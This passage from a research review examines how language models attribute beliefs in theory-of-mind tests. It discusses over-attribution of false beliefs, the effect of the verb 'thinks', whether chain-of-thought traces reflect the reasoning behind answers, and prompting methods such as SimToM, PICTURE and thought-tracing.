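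BigToM's answer key also has problems. In the true-belief version of Noor's story, the coworker swaps the milk "while Noor is attending to another task", and the next sentence says that Noor sees the swap. The intended answer, almond milk, is reasonable, but the first sentence suggests that she wasn't looking, so a reader has to decide that the second overrides it. If a model's reasoning included doubt about whether she noticed, that doubt would have a basis in the text.

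Kim and colleagues asked 510 people to answer 600 BigToM questions, 100 of each main type, with about 13 people per question. They kept the 249 questions on which more than 90% agreed. The discarded questions often had incoherent stories or debatable options. For direct questions about beliefs, average agreement was 94% when the belief was false but only 78% when it was true. For questions that ask what a character will do, average agreement was 69% when the belief was false and 90% when it was true.

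On the remaining 249 questions, o3-mini scored 97.2% at high effort, making seven errors. Given the agreement rates, many of these questions were probably true-belief questions about actions. If so, o3-mini must have attributed false beliefs on them far less often than it did on Paraphrased ToMi. The over-attribution seems to depend heavily on the test, and perhaps on how clearly the story shows that the character knows the truth.

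Incorrect answer keys cannot fully explain the trend in o3-mini, because the questions were the same at every level of effort. But they could contribute to it, since a model that thinks for longer has more chances to find a gap in an ambiguous story and treat it as a reason for doubt. Repeating BigToM's agreement check on Paraphrased ToMi would show how much of the 71.5% comes from questions that people also find unclear.

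### The effect of "thinks"

Over-attribution also occurs in models that write no reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) recounts an early example about a character named Sam and a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to the statement that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

More systematic evidence comes from 192 short passages that differ in what a character knows and in how the last sentence begins. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and then watches Marta move it to the fridge. He goes out for snacks and comes home. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The experimenters compare the probabilities the model assigns to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word and count the more probable word as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything.

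Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on these passages in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. The table gives the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, when the models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason.

| Model size (parameters) | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
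|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

Changing the verb to "thinks" raised the 13-billion-parameter model's over-attribution of false beliefs from about 10% to 81%. With that wording, the model seems very good at questions about false beliefs and very bad at questions about true ones, much like o3-mini at high effort.

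Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed the same model through training. The drop in true-belief accuracy after "thinks" appeared suddenly, late in pretraining, and later training stages did not remove it. They also asked about the character who had moved the object. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage, although Marta had put the wine in the fridge herself. In separate questions, the model could usually identify who had moved the object, so the verb seems to have affected its answer more than facts it could report.

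People also respond to the verb. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 open-weight models with 613 people who each read one passage. By their estimates, "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the original location by about 2.8 for people and 2.9 for the median model, and the effect was stronger in larger models. They suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that it isn't, because a speaker who knew John was right would normally say that he knows. People were still much better at accounting for what the character had seen, answering 82.7% of questions correctly, compared with 74.5% for the best models.

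Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the verb's effect by changing the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They averaged the difference in activity between passages with "thinks" and the same passages with an action verb, then added that difference while the model processed other passages. Adding it lowered true-belief accuracy in passages without "thinks", and subtracting it raised accuracy. This is causal evidence that information tied to the verb pushes the model towards attributing false beliefs.

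Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found some of the components that Qwen2.5-14B uses to answer false-belief questions. Some track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and others then retrieve the answer. A cue that wrongly signalled such a difference might be enough to produce a false-belief answer, but the study did not test whether the word "thinks" acts as such a cue.

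Some models that answer directly do not have this bias. GPT-4o leaned towards reality without a chain of thought, and the smallest OLMo 2 model did so with either verb.

### Creating the bias or amplifying it

Reasoning probably does not create the tendency, since the results for "thinks" show it in models that have only learned to predict text. Those models may have picked it up from how people use the verb. Reasoning could still strengthen it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models with reasoning training depended more on the choice of verb than base models did and lost accuracy on true beliefs, whereas ordinary instruction training weakened the effect. But only two of their model families had reasoning versions, and the estimates are imprecise. The experiment also prevented those models from reasoning before they answered, as they normally would.

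If reasoning does amplify the bias, the wording of the trace might be the cause. A model that works through a story about David will probably write sentences such as "David thinks the wine is in the...", even when the question asks only where he will look. The verb "thinks" pushes the small models towards a false belief, and a longer trace would include it more often. This explanation would fit GPT-4o and o3-mini, but not o1, whose bias weakened with effort, or QwQ, which leans the other way. There is also no direct evidence that o3-mini responds to the verb as OLMo 2 does. Accuracy scores cannot settle this, because they don't show whether the false belief came from such a phrase or from an earlier misreading of who was in the room.

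## Where unsupported mental states enter the reasoning

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model invented a belief, lost track of the story or reached its answer in a way that doesn't appear in its trace. Checking the trace requires a record of what the character should believe at each point. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote such a record by hand. They started with seven classic false-belief stories, some about a moved object and some about a mislabelled container, and altered each in up to ten ways. After every sentence, they noted what the main character believes, allowing more than one answer where the text is ambiguous.

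Each of the resulting 68 stories has up to 16 questions. Some are about the character's false belief. The others are controls about the facts, a character who knows the truth, or a character who finds the container open. Six open models answered the questions both directly and after listing the character's belief at each sentence.

### A belief for every sentence

In one altered story, Esther finds a gift box. The table shows a shortened version with the correct account of what she thinks is inside. The last column is a made-up chain of reasoning that goes wrong.

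| Event | Correct chain | Incorrect chain |
|---|---|---|
| Esther finds a closed gift box with a card | unknown | unknown |
| She shakes it and can tell that it holds small pieces, such as truffles or licorice | unknown | unknown |
| The card is from her parents, who are sure she will like the present | unknown | unknown |
| She had told them that she enjoys chocolate truffles and no other sweets, not even licorice | truffles | truffles |
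| The box contains licorice | truffles | licorice |
| She does not open it | truffles | licorice |

The comparison shows that the error occurs at the fifth event, but not why. The model may have given Esther its own knowledge of the contents, which is the omniscient view again. Or it may have invented a suspicion on her part that her parents had forgotten what she likes. Either mistake would produce the same entry, "licorice", because the format records beliefs but not the reasons for them.

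The correct chain also goes beyond the text, since the story never states that Esther works out what her parents would have bought. A very literal model might keep writing "unknown" through the last step and get the answer wrong. Models that infer unstated thoughts are more likely to answer questions like this one correctly.

A chain can also include an unsupported belief and still reach the right answer. In a simpler example from Nickel and colleagues, an opaque bag contains sweets but is labelled "vegetables". The correct chain for the character's belief about the contents is "unknown", then "vegetables", while an incorrect chain is "sweets", then "vegetables". The first step of the incorrect chain assumes knowledge she can't have, but the final answer is right because the label replaces that belief.

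### Gains on the classic stories

The table gives the six models' average accuracy on questions about the false belief, or about whatever belief replaces it in the altered story.

| Change to the story | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| A known liar describes the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The question is about a different character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
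| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| The character relies on a past pattern | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| The character can't understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The character infers the contents from someone's feelings or tastes | 37.6% | 25.5% |

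The gain on the unaltered stories is evidence against the idea that reasoning harms answers to simple belief questions in general. Most of the gain came from two models, Vicuna (27.3% to 81.8%) and Yi (42.9% to 100%). Llama 3 had a perfect score with and without reasoning, and Mixtral fell from 92.9% to 78.6%, a difference of two questions.

The beliefs in these stories are false, so a model could also score higher by becoming more likely to answer with a false belief, as GPT-4o did on the reworded ToMi stories. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models did not do much worse on the control questions about characters who know the truth.

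Nickel and colleagues report percentages precise enough to recover the approximate number of correct answers. With the beliefs written out, the five models other than Mixtral gave 19 more correct answers to the 66 false-belief questions on the unaltered classic stories, and only 7 fewer to the 437 control questions. Mixtral gave 2 fewer correct false-belief answers and 12 more correct control answers. Writing out the beliefs therefore seems to have helped most of these models follow the stories, with little sign of a general shift towards attributing false beliefs.

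### How large the losses are

The two largest average losses, both of 12.1 percentage points, are based on few answers. When the character had to draw a conclusion from someone's feelings or tastes, the models' combined correct answers fell from 30 to 20 out of 80. When the object changed by itself, they fell from 30 to 23 out of 54. No model had more than 14 questions of either kind.

For every model, the 95% confidence interval for each of these two losses includes zero, so chance could explain any one of them. Four of the six models did worse on each kind of story, which makes a real effect more plausible, but they all answered the same few questions, so a single confusing story could have misled several of them. Llama 3, the most accurate of the six overall, improved from 50% to 57.1% on the first kind and stayed at 50% on the second.

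The losses also don't look like the result of models attributing false beliefs too often. In Esther's case, the correct answer is her false belief that the box contains truffles. In an example of an object that changes by itself, Charlie buys green mangos, which ripen and turn red without his knowing, so the correct answer is presumably that he thinks they are green. A model that gets these questions wrong has failed to attribute a false belief, perhaps reporting the facts instead.

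The closest tests of over-attribution are the stories with a transparent container and those in which the character packed or labelled the container, because the character should know what is inside. When the models wrote out the beliefs, average accuracy rose by about 4.5 points on each type of story. It was still about 50% or lower, so the models made many mistakes of this kind, but writing out the beliefs didn't add to them on average.

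### Errors about the facts

Nickel and colleagues report that accuracy also fell on many of the control questions, including those about the true state of the world. They give no separate figures for these questions, but the changes can be estimated from the overall scores. With a chain of thought, Llama 2, Vicuna, Yi and DBRX did at least as well on the false-belief questions but slightly worse overall, so they must have lost accuracy on the controls. If about one question in eight concerned the false belief, these four models lost between one and three percentage points on the controls, while Mixtral gained about seven and Llama 3 about two.

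The losses were larger in the stories where an object changes by itself. Correct answers to the control questions in these stories fell from about 67% to 62% across the six models, and from 63% to 51% for DBRX.

A model that can't keep track of whether the mangos are green or red will make mistakes about the mangos as well as about what Charlie believes. This confusion could account for some of the loss on belief questions in these stories. Invented beliefs can't explain a wrong answer about the mangos' colour unless the model has confused the character's belief with the facts.

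### What a correlation can show about cause

To find out whether the models' answers depended on their chains, Nickel and colleagues measured how often a correct chain went with a correct answer. They count a chain as correct if its beliefs match the hand-written ones in order and it ends on the right belief. It may skip repeated entries. They then calculate the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables:

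φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of questions with a correct chain and a correct answer, b the number with a correct chain and a wrong answer, c the number with a wrong chain and a correct answer, and d the number with both wrong. A φ of 1 means the chain and answer are always right or wrong together, and 0 means they are unrelated. If a model answers 100 questions with a = 35, b = 5, c = 20 and d = 40, φ is 0.53, although 20 of its 55 correct answers followed a wrong chain.

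The coefficients were 0.584 for Llama 3, 0.549 for Llama 2, 0.489 for DBRX, 0.429 for Mixtral, 0.342 for Vicuna and 0.306 for Yi. Nickel and colleagues consider a model faithful if the correlation is at least 0.4, and four of the six met that threshold. They conclude that models generally fail because their intermediate steps are flawed, and are not making up reasoning to justify an answer they had already chosen.

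The correlation between the chain and the answer doesn't establish that the chain determines the answer. A model's answer could be fixed as "truffles" before it starts reasoning, and it could then write a chain that leads to that answer. A difficult story could also cause errors in both the chain and the answer without either affecting the other.

Part of the correlation also comes from the definition. A correct chain has to end on the correct belief, and the answer is normally that belief, so a model only has to repeat its last entry to look faithful. One of the paper's alternative measures scores the share of a chain that matches the hand-written beliefs, without requiring the endings to agree. The correlation was lower with that measure in five of the six models, falling from 0.584 to 0.370 for Llama 3 and from 0.489 to 0.214 for DBRX. The two measures differ in other ways, so the drop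 isn't a precise estimate of how much the shared ending contributes.

A better test of cause would be to change the chain and see whether the answer changes too. An experimenter could replace "truffles" with "unknown" halfway through the chain for Esther's story and let the model continue. If it still answered "truffles", the original entry probably did not produce the answer. Another way is to stop the chain early, as Caldarella and colleagues did with questions about images. Nickel and colleagues did neither, though they cite two 2023 studies, led by Miles Turpin and Tamera Lanham, that cast doubt on whether written reasoning determines a model's answers.

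### The placebo effect in Mixtral

Asking for a chain of thought might raise accuracy even when the chain is wrong, perhaps because the longer prompt or the required format helps. Nickel and colleagues call this a placebo effect. To look for it, they grouped the questions by whether the model's chain was correct, then compared each group's accuracy with and without the chain of thought.

In five models, accuracy improved substantially only when the chain was correct. Mixtral's answers, however, improved even with incorrect chains, sometimes more than with correct ones. The researchers suggest that biases in its reasoning steps may be responsible, but they don't test this. For Mixtral at least, a false entry in the chain is poor evidence that its answer will be wrong.

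The pattern in the other five is less informative than it seems. Researchers can sort the questions only after the model has written its chains, and the correct chains probably come from the questions the model handles best. Correct chains also end on the right belief by definition, so good answers are expected. The comparison would be fairer if the experimenters supplied both correct and incorrect chains for the same questions.

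### "Reasoning hallucinations"

To explain the lower scores, Nickel and colleagues suggest that chain of thought can introduce noise or "reasoning hallucinations" where the logic isn't mathematical or symbolic. They did not count hallucinations, however, and a list of beliefs such as "unknown, truffles, licorice" leaves almost no room for an invented event or motive.

They also suggest that a chain of thought adds so much intermediate text that the model may give less weight to an early detail, such as the fact that a character can't read. The model would then reason as though the detail were absent, without inventing anything.

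This fits the stories with a label the character can't understand, where accuracy fell by 8.3 points, but it doesn't fit the results as a whole. The researchers describe six of the ten alterations as depending on an early detail about what a character knows or can perceive, or how someone or something behaves. Accuracy fell on three of these and rose on the other three. The largest gain in the study, 25 points, was on stories where the model must remember that a speaker usually lies.

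The forced format limits how far these results apply to models that reason freely. The researchers showed each model one example of the format and left out reasoning models because they couldn't control how those models structured their reasoning. A reasoning model can consider at length whether Esther noticed a rattle or mistrusts her parents, while the six models tested had to move on to the next sentence. The study may therefore understate how often free reasoning leads models to invent mental states, and it can't show whether that freedom also helps them catch such mistakes.

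The six models were also old by 2026. They all date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, with Llama 3 and DBRX the newest. The researchers discarded responses that didn't follow the required format, which left Yi with only six usable false-belief questions about objects that change by themselves. They also have no human scores for the altered stories, so we don't know how many people would say that Esther expects truffles.

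### Five kinds of error in free reasoning

A more direct way to look for invented mental states is to read the traces of models that reason freely. Gong and colleagues inspected the reasoning behind wrong answers on their three test sets and identified five recurring kinds of error apart from option matching.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | The model relies on something the text doesn't support | It chooses a red basket because that "sounds plausible" |
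| State tracking | It loses track of the order of events or of who saw them | Owen leaves before the last move, but the model gives him a belief based on that move |
| Perspective attribution | It answers from the wrong point of view or about the wrong mental state | It reasons that A saw the object in a place, so B must think it is there |
| Discourse misinterpretation | It treats a claim, joke or question as a fact | Someone claims the object is in a place, and the model assumes it is there and that everyone knows |
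| Common sense and causation | It applies a familiar script or adds a cause that the text doesn't support | It takes a conversation for a negotiation and concludes that the other person is cautious |

Errors in evidence grounding and errors in common sense and causation are the two of the five types that involve invention. Only the negotiation example contains an invented attitude. The red basket is invented evidence about an object, and a model could make the same mistake in a story without people.

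The other three kinds can also lead the model to attribute an unsupported belief to a character. Owen's comes from the model's mistake about the events, and correcting that mistake would remove it. With the supposed negotiation, the model gets every event right but adds a purpose to them, so checking who was in the room would not help.

The difference affects which remedies are likely to work. A list of who saw each event should prevent many errors in state tracking. An invented motive needs a different check, such as asking the model to quote the text that supports it. That check would have to allow legitimate inferences, since no sentence in Esther's story states that she expects truffles.

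Gong and colleagues give no frequencies for the five kinds, so invented motives may be common or rare. Their short examples look like simplified illustrations rather than complete traces. Because they looked for these errors only behind wrong answers, they can't say how often a model invents a motive and still answers correctly, which they would need to know to show that invention makes an error more likely. The 2023 count of hallucinations by He and colleagues doesn't provide that figure, since it didn't count invented thoughts separately.

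The length results from the same study by Gong and colleagues don't provide the missing information, since a long trace can contain any of the five errors or none.

### When the question contains the answer

A model can get a belief question wrong even when there is nothing to infer. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test set of 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. Some take the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is a true or false statement. The answer is yes either way, because the speaker has just stated the belief.

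For example, a user might write, "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon?" A model that answers no because the wall is not visible from the Moon has answered a question about the wall instead of the user's belief. Suzgun and colleagues found that models often disputed false statements in this way.

The mistake resembles the omniscient view and is the opposite of false-belief over-attribution, since the model denies a false belief that is explicit in the text. Losing track of a long story can't be the cause, because there is no long story to track.

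The models averaged 80.7% on questions about a third person's false beliefs, but only 54.4% on questions about the speaker's own. This suggests that they could usually follow the meaning of "believes", and that something about a user's own mistaken statement led them to correct it. One cause may be that developers train chatbots to correct misinformation, though the scores alone can't establish that.

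Other questions added the word "really," as in "Do I really believe that p?" Some models treated this as a sign that the speaker had doubts. The speaker states a belief and never mentions doubt, so inferring it is closer to inventing a mental state than disputing the fact is. But people seldom ask whether they really believe something unless they are unsure, so the word may be another of the misleading hints that Hu, Sosa and Ullman warned about.

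None of the 15 models in that study was a reasoning model. A later paper from the same team, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models, including DeepSeek-R1. On questions about the speaker's own beliefs, R1's accuracy fell from over 90% when the belief was true to 14.4% when it was false. GPT-4o's fell from 98.2% to 64.4%.

Training a model to reason at length is therefore not enough to prevent this error. R1's lower score doesn't show that reasoning caused the error, because R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than whether they reason. Comparing one model with its thinking on and off would be more informative, especially if the experimenters checked whether the model first noted the stated belief in its traces and then gave reasons to dismiss it.

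## Whether simulating a character's perspective helps

Remedies such as Slow-to-Fast change how much a model reasons, but the problem may lie more in the form of its reasoning. A model that reasons freely works from the whole story, including everything the character missed, while perspective prompting makes it work out the character's point of view first. If the form is the problem, perspective prompting should improve answers even when the model writes about as much as before.

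### Keeping only what the character knows

Wilf and colleagues based their two-prompt method, SimToM, on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

For the usual Sally-Anne story, the first prompt asks which events Sally knows about. A correct response lists her putting the marble in the basket and leaving the room, but not Anne moving the marble to the box. The second prompt contains only those two events, tells the model that it is Sally, and asks where she will look. Nothing in the shortened story suggests that the marble is in the box, so the model has little reason to choose it.

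If Sally stays and watches, a correct filter keeps every event and the answer is "the box". But if the filter drops the move by mistake, the model will answer "the basket", which is false-belief over-attribution, even though it reasons correctly from the sentences in its prompt. It can't correct the mistake because the prompt no longer mentions the move.

The filtering involves little imagination, since each prompt supplies a good part of the solution for its test set. The ToMi prompt lists rules, for example that characters know about everything that happens in a room while they are in it. The BigToM prompt instructs the model to return the story unchanged if the character notices the unexpected event, and otherwise to keep only what came before that event.

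### Gains on BigToM and ToMi

Wilf and colleagues tested four models available in 2023. Each cell lists the accuracy of a direct answer, a step-by-step prompt and SimToM, in that order.

| Model | BigToM, false belief | BigToM, true belief | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 / 31.5 / 70.5 | 59.8 / 65.8 / 44.0 | 28.3 / 24.0 / 40.0 | 50.8 / 58.8 / 46.5 |
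| Llama 2 13B | 41.3 / 52.3 / 61.8 | 61.5 / 59.8 / 54.3 | 39.3 / 16.5 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 63.5 / 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 / 56.3 / 70.5 | 91.8 / 95.5 / 92.8 | 67.3 / 34.0 / 81.0 | 54.3 / 77.5 / 51.0 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 / 93.3 / 92.0 | 96.0 / 97.8 / 98.0 | 25.5 / 74.3 / 87.8 | 90.8 / 61.8 / 81.8 |

On false beliefs, SimToM beat the step-by-step prompt in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 on BigToM, where SimToM led to five fewer correct answers out of 400. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% to 94% on the more direct questions, which asked what the character believes, but rose from 87.5% to 90% on questions about what the character will do.

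GPT-4's ToMi scores are the best evidence here that the form of reasoning matters. Its over-attribution rate was about 9% when it answered directly, 38% with a step-by-step prompt and 18% with SimToM's perspective prompt, which also gave the highest false-belief accuracy. The smaller models don't show this pattern consistently. On ToMi, GPT-3.5 scored 47 points higher on false beliefs with SimToM than with the step-by-step prompt, but 26.5 points lower on true beliefs.

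Much of GPT-3.5's change may have come from the rules in the prompt. When Wilf and colleagues added the same rules to an ordinary step-by-step prompt, its false-belief accuracy on ToMi rose from 34.0% to 78.8% and its true-belief accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.0%. Both new scores are close to SimToM's. The researchers conclude that the rules make no difference, which is roughly true for direct answers but not for step-by-step ones. They don't report this comparison for GPT-4.

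### When the filter is wrong

A filter can keep too much or too little. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives an example of each from GPT-3.5. In one, a baker called Amaury doesn't notice that his assistant has swapped his raisins for sultanas. The filter kept the sentence about the swap and removed the one saying that Amaury didn't notice. The model then answered that Amaury believes the jar contains sultanas, a natural reading of what was left.

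In the other story, Liam is in the front yard, where there is a radish in a crate. He leaves before Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The filter kept only Liam's arrival and departure, so the model had to choose between "crate" and "bottle" with no information about the radish. It chose the bottle.

Jeon and Lee checked the filtering on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. GPT-3.5 kept an event the character didn't know about in 18% of them, and dropped an event the character did know about in 30%. Since it answered about 81% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly, many of these mistakes must have been harmless. On a true-belief question, dropping a known event is the mistake that can create a false belief.

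Better filtering would remove most of the remaining errors on false-belief questions. When Wilf and colleagues paid four people to write the filtered stories, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly on both test sets.

Jeon and Lee's method, PICTURE, gives the model the whole story and asks it to state what the character does and doesn't know, then think step by step. In Amaury's case, GPT-3.5 first wrote that he was aware of the swap, a mental state the story doesn't support. It then cited the sentence saying that he didn't notice and corrected itself. SimToM's filter had removed that sentence.

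GPT-4o's scores on BigToM suggest that stating what a character doesn't know does not push a model towards over-attribution. Its accuracy on all questions was 93.9% with a step-by-step prompt, 91.9% with SimToM and 97.3% with PICTURE. On the half of the questions that are about true beliefs, the scores work out at about 98%, 92% and 98%. So SimToM made GPT-4o slightly worse on true beliefs, while PICTURE did not.

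The difference on ToMi is probably larger. If GPT-4o answered all the memory and reality questions correctly, as GPT-4 did, its true-belief accuracy was about 64% with a step-by-step prompt, 60% with SimToM and 89% with PICTURE.

### Mixed results on other tasks

SimToM's gains don't reliably carry over to other kinds of social question. *UniToMBench* (Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues, 2025) applied SimToM to eight ToMBench tasks and two sets of new stories. The table gives the change from the ordinary prompt in percentage points.

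| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcomes | −24.7 | +5.0 | −7.0 | −10.3 | −5.3 |
| Scalar implicature | +15.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −8.5 | −5.0 |
| Persuasion | +13.1 | +1.3 | +2.6 | −10.5 | −6.6 |
| False belief | −26.6 | −10.0 | −5.0 | −11.3 | −5.6 |
| Faux pas | −23.6 | +5.9 | −8.8 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| Ambiguous stories | −1.0 | +4.5 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −5.0 |
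| Hints | +44.6 | +6.8 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −5.9 |
| Strange stories | +7.4 | +13.0 | −10.4 | −4.8 | −6.9 |
| Evolving stories | −13.7 | +0.2 | −3.5 | −8.2 | −6.5 |
| Multiple interactions | +1.8 | −8.2 | +10.0 | −5.9 | −8.0 |

GPT-4o improved on seven of the ten tasks, while Llama 3 and Gemma 2 got worse on all of them. GPT-3.5's large swings are hard to interpret. With the ordinary prompt, it scored 2% on scalar implicature (inferring, for example, that "some" means "not all"), below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many of its responses contained no answer that the scoring could recognise.

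False belief, the task closest to SimToM's original purpose, is the only one on which all five models did worse. GPT-4o's scores fell on questions about what a container holds (81% to 67.5%) and on second-order questions about contents (95% to 72%) and locations (88% to 76%). Its score on ordinary questions about where a character thinks an object is rose slightly, from 96% to 97%.

Thiyagarajan and colleagues say that SimToM can make models fabricate beliefs, overthink simple questions and write longer responses. They make this claim when explaining why they built the test set, but they report no response lengths or examples of simulated answers to support it. The lower scores could equally come from bad filtering or badly formatted answers. The errors they describe include models responding as if all the characters shared the same knowledge, which is closer to the omniscient view than to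 inventing a false belief.

A small test by Wilf and colleagues, who applied SimToM to 30 questions about real blog posts, provides some direct evidence of invention. In one post, the writer wonders why a romantic interest hasn't replied. Speaking as the romantic interest, GPT-3.5 suggested "other priorities such as schoolwork", based on a passing mention of studying, which led to the right answer. In other cases the model made things up, and once it built a detailed perspective on an entirely invented premise. Wilf and colleagues don't say how often the model made things up.

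In a ToMi story the narrator knows everything, so taking Sally's perspective means removing the information she doesn't have. A blogger doesn't know what the other person is thinking, so to take that person's perspective the model has to add thoughts that aren't in the post. The same instruction that prevents errors on ToMi can therefore cause them on blog posts.

More recent tests on small models also found uneven effects. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, SimToM changed the HiToM scores of three models by less than two points. On OpenToM, it raised the scores of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by about five points but lowered GPT-oss-20B's by one. This version of SimToM kept the full story in the second prompt, so events the character didn't know about could still mislead the model.

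### Tracing several possible thoughts

A model could also keep several possible beliefs in play and check them against what the character does. Kim and colleagues built their thought-tracing method on this idea, borrowing its structure from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique for updating a set of weighted guesses as evidence arrives. A language model carries out most of the steps:

1. It divides the story into a sequence of situations and actions by the character.
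2. For each step in the sequence, it infers what the character perceived.
3. It proposes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts, with equal weights, and updates each one as the story continues.
4. Whenever the character acts, it rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis. These ratings become the new weights.
5. If one or two hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the program draws four new ones at random from the old set, in proportion to their weights. If the hypotheses have become too similar, the model rephrases them.
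6. It writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses for each step.

The model never sees the question while it traces. Afterwards, it receives the question together with the story and the summaries.

The weight of hypothesis i at step t is:

wᵢ = p(aₜ | hᵢ, earlier steps, sₜ, pₜ)

Here aₜ is the character's action, hᵢ the hypothesis, sₜ the situation and pₜ what the character perceived. The model chooses the probability from six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

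For a made-up example, suppose that Sally comes back and goes straight to the basket:

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of going to the basket | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the marble is in the basket | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| She thinks it is in the box | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| She thinks Anne has taken it home | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| She has forgotten about the marble | 0.1 | 0.083 |

The effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², is the usual measure of how evenly the weight is spread. It would be 4 if all the weights were equal, and here it is about 1.7. Kim and colleagues resample when it falls below 2, so the program would draw a new set of hypotheses, with three copies of the basket hypothesis on average.

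The weights measure how well a thought predicts behaviour, not whether the text supports it. A hypothesis that Sally thinks Anne moved the marble and then put it back as a trick would predict the same action, so it would probably get a high rating too. The weights also can't help if the story ends before Sally returns, because she has done nothing since the move that could distinguish the hypotheses.

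This may be why the perception step matters more on Paraphrased ToMi. Removing it lowered the average scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13 to 20 points, while removing the weights lowered them by 2 to 4.

### The effect on true and false beliefs

The table gives false-belief accuracy, then true-belief accuracy, on Paraphrased ToMi. In the last column, the model reasons step by step after reading the traced thoughts.

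| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Thought-tracing | Tracing, then step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 / 80.5 | 76.0 / 58.0 | 84.5 / 67.5 | 83.0 / 65.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5 / 70.0 | 66.5 / 62.5 | 62.0 / 80.5 | 87.5 / 66.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5 / 66.0 | 70.5 / 46.0 | 83.0 / 65.5 | 73.5 / 49.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.0 / 75.5 | 63.0 / 72.5 | 63.0 / 85.5 | 80.0 / 72.0 |

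Thought-tracing improved Llama's and Qwen's scores on both true and false beliefs. Gemini gained nearly 40 points on false beliefs with almost no loss on true ones. GPT-4o scored lower on true beliefs with tracing (67.5%) than when it answered directly (80.5%), but it did better on both kinds of question than with a step-by-step prompt. Its signal-detection sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.91 with the step-by-step prompt to 1.47 with tracing, while its bias towards false beliefs stayed about the same.

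Adding free reasoning after the tracing lowered true-belief accuracy in all four models, by 13.5 to 16 points in three of them. Llama and Qwen gained more on false beliefs than they lost on true ones, but Gemini got worse on both. The traced thoughts were the same with or without the extra reasoning, so the reasoning seems to have brought back some of the models' tendency to attribute false beliefs to characters.

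GPT-4o with thought-tracing also scored higher on Paraphrased ToMi than R1, o3-mini and the higher-effort versions of o1, while writing less. If the length count covers only the finished trace, it understates how much the model wrote, because the method also generates and rates hypotheses that don't appear in the trace.

On MMToM-QA, where someone searches a home, thought-tracing improved all four models' answers about beliefs but lowered their scores on questions about what the person was looking for. Llama's score fell the most, from 42.9% to 27.6%. Kim and colleagues found that models often guessed that the person wanted an object they kept seeing, even though the person ignored it and kept searching. This unsupported goal conflicts with the person's actions, which the weights are supposed to reflect.

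### Starting the answer in someone's shoes

The simplest method, used in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026), is to start the model's response with "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes", where A is the character's name, and let the model continue. The paper compares this with starting the response with "Let's think step-by-step". The table gives average accuracy on first-order questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.

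| Model and test set | Direct answer | "Step-by-step" opening | "Shoes" opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ToMATO | 65.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMATO | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMATO | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral 7B, ToMBench | 49.3% | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMBench | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMBench | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

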